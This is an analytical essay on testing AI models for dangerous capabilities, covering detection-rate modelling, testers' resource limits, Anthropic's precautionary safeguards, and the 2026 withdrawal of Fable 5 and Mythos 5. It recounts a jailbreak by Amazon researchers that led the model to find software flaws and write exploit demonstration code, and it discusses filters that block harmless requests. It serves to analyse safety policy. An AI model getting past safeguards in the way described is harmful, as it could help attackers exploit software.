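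Failing to adjust the cutoff for a weak test creates the opposite problem. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* presents a mathematical model in which weak testing leads either to underestimated danger or to a late warning that systems have crossed a threshold. If the detection rate is the same at every level of danger, the average underestimate eventually becomes inversely proportional to that rate, so tests with a quarter of the detection rate produce an underestimate four times as large.

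In the model's main example, danger runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is 5, and new systems become one point more dangerous at each step. When the threshold is crossed, strong tests detect it after half a step on average. Tests with a quarter of that detection rate take 1.5 steps and have just under a 10% chance of missing it altogether.

If detection drops off above level 6, the chance of missing the crossing rises to about 10% with the strong tests and 40% with the weak ones. The average delay with the weak tests falls to 1.27 steps, but only because the average excludes undetected crossings. If the threshold lies above the point where detection drops off, the chance of missing the crossing exceeds 80% with either set of tests. Testing only for the most severe dangers also gives developers little warning as systems approach the threshold.

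The model assumes that tests never give false positives, so it can show the benefit of more testing but not how many false alarms the extra tests would cause. The paper also describes how staff under a tight deadline may dismiss the first real signs of danger as false positives and put their remaining effort into justifying that decision. Competition adds to the problem by drawing money and staff away from tests for the more severe dangers.

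### Too little time and computing power

Outside testers have described similar pressures. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, from July 2026, reports that some now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several testers often share a single connection that caps the number of requests, so they cannot run large evaluations in the time they have.

Computing costs also limit how many runs testers can do. At about $10 per attempt, the average for the UK AI Security Institute's longer cyberattack tests, the three sets of clean runs in Kaur's example would cost about $9,000, $92,000 and $920,000. A government or large developer could afford even the largest set for one capability, but a small nonprofit testing for several might not be able to.

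Test material can be expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyberattack test based on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal's team would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributes many of these limits to developers giving access voluntarily, which means testers "have to stay on their good side". This may also affect how testers weigh their own mistakes, since they could lose access to the next model after a false alarm, while a missed failure might go unnoticed.

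### Safeguards before proof

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards although it had not determined that the model needed them. Its policy at the time sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and all its earlier models had used level 2. Level 3 added filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. The policy required level 3 if a model reached a capability threshold or if the company had not yet shown that it was far enough below one, so an inconclusive test was a reason to apply the stronger safeguards.

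Anthropic wrote in a report on the decision that Opus 4 had done clearly better than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for level 3. It kept the option of removing the protections if further testing showed they were unnecessary.

The release rule helps explain this choice. Anthropic's alternative to releasing the model without protections was to release it with them, and needless filters do much less harm than a needless delay. The company expected the filters to use a moderate amount of extra computing and block some legitimate questions. If needless filters do a tenth as much harm as a needless delay, a loss ratio of 100 becomes 1,000, and the developer should apply the filters unless the odds of danger are below one in 1,000. Precautions that do little harm when they aren't needed are therefore worth taking on much weaker evidence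 than more harmful ones.

By February 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. The company had also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous too. Such studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended.

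Anthropic continued to take the cautious option for its own models, but conceded that its uncertainty made a "weak external case" for asking other companies and governments to act. It had once hoped that a model crossing a threshold would create agreement about the danger. The cost of safeguards was also a growing obstacle. Level 3 safeguards had proved affordable, but a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models. Anthropic cited a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers was not yet possible. It therefore separated the measures it would take alone from those it recommended for the whole industry.

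Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which covers new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, raises a similar problem. An evaluator can conclude that a model is below the threshold by pointing to one missing skill, but needs evidence about nearly every step to conclude that the model has reached it. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence for Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, and noted that the judgement depended heavily on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

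In November 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would catch a step change in advance. Both views can be correct, because tests and expert judgement can be accurate for a model that improves gradually on its predecessor but give a late warning about one that improves suddenly, even with a safety buffer.

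### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, the US government acted on a test result that Anthropic considered a false alarm. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

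The government's letter cited national security but gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported that officials feared people could get around the models' safeguards. RANE (2026), a risk intelligence company, wrote that the order reportedly followed a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, which raised concern in the White House about China's access to Mythos 5.

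Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to less capable models. Many found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

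If those results are right, the safeguards did fail, but the alarm about serious help was false because an attacker would have gained nothing that other models did not already offer. The company had an interest in this conclusion, and the government did not publish its own analysis. Officials also had to act before anyone had completed those comparisons. A jailbreak first found on a minor task might also work on a more dangerous one, and withdrawing a model briefly gives testers time to check.

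Anthropic said the order disrupted a product that hundreds of millions of people could use, and argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Testers may be able to find a narrow jailbreak in every model, so this is a strong argument against recalling a model over any jailbreak, but a weaker one against temporarily withdrawing a model with unusual abilities while testers investigate it.

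The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so the finding continued to disrupt users' work after the models returned.

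Fable 5 already had what Anthropic calls a "safety margin". The company sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past them still doesn't reach anything dangerous. It had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and considered the extra false alarms acceptable because the margin let it offer the model's other abilities to the public.

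Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how much work it requires, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale could help governments avoid treating a minor finding as an emergency. But rating how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools requires comparisons like those Anthropic ran after the models had gone offline.

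### Precaution and proportionality

Kaivanto distinguishes weak forms of precaution from strong ones. Under the weak form, which appears in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against a threat of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version, which 32 scientists, lawyers and activists signed in 1998, also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. The strongest version requires scientific evidence that the damage will not occur, which no test of a frontier model could provide.

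The best case for precaution in releasing AI models rests on irreversibility. Economists have shown that waiting has a value of its own when a decision cannot be undone and better information is coming. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this argument in 1974 about building on wilderness. A society that preserves the land can still develop it later, but it cannot restore the wilderness once it has built there. Similarly, a developer cannot recall a model's weights once it has published them. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did in June 2026, but it cannot undo an attack that has already happened.

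Two other considerations support precaution. Tests usually underestimate what a model can do, and the people who decide on a release seldom suffer the full consequences of a missed failure. Both make releasing too early more likely, so treating an uncertain result as a reason for safeguards partly corrects for them.

Proportionality means matching the strength of a safeguard to the evidence of danger and to the burden it imposes. Anthropic says that the governance of AI risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". The best argument for this view is that restricting a model prevents little harm if attackers can already get the same help from other models, while its legitimate users lose the benefits that it alone provides. Some of those users defend computer networks or study disease, so an excessive restriction can itself lead to deaths.

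Unpredictable precautions also cause problems. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, as saying that the June withdrawal and similar episodes illustrate "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Companies may be less willing to allow testing by outside researchers if they cannot tell which findings will lead to a recall. Governments that repeatedly act on weak findings may also find it harder to persuade people when the evidence is strong.

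Under the "innovation principle", a counterpart to the precautionary principle, regulators should count the benefits that society loses when they stop or delay a technology. Its most extreme supporters would let developers proceed unless someone makes a compelling case that the technology will cause serious harm. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because under both, regulators must weigh all the losses from wrongly allowing a technology and from wrongly restricting it. Regulators then restrict the technology if the ratio of the first loss to the second is high, allow its release if the ratio is low, and wait and monitor if it is in between.

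People could accept both weak principles and still disagree about nearly every frontier model release, because they would put different numbers into the same rule. Limiting a release to fewer users can narrow the disagreement by reducing the harm from both mistakes. Anthropic, for example, gave the less restricted Mythos 5 only to trusted partners. But a trial with trusted users is much better at revealing false alarms than missed failures, because it excludes the people most likely to find and exploit a dangerous ability.
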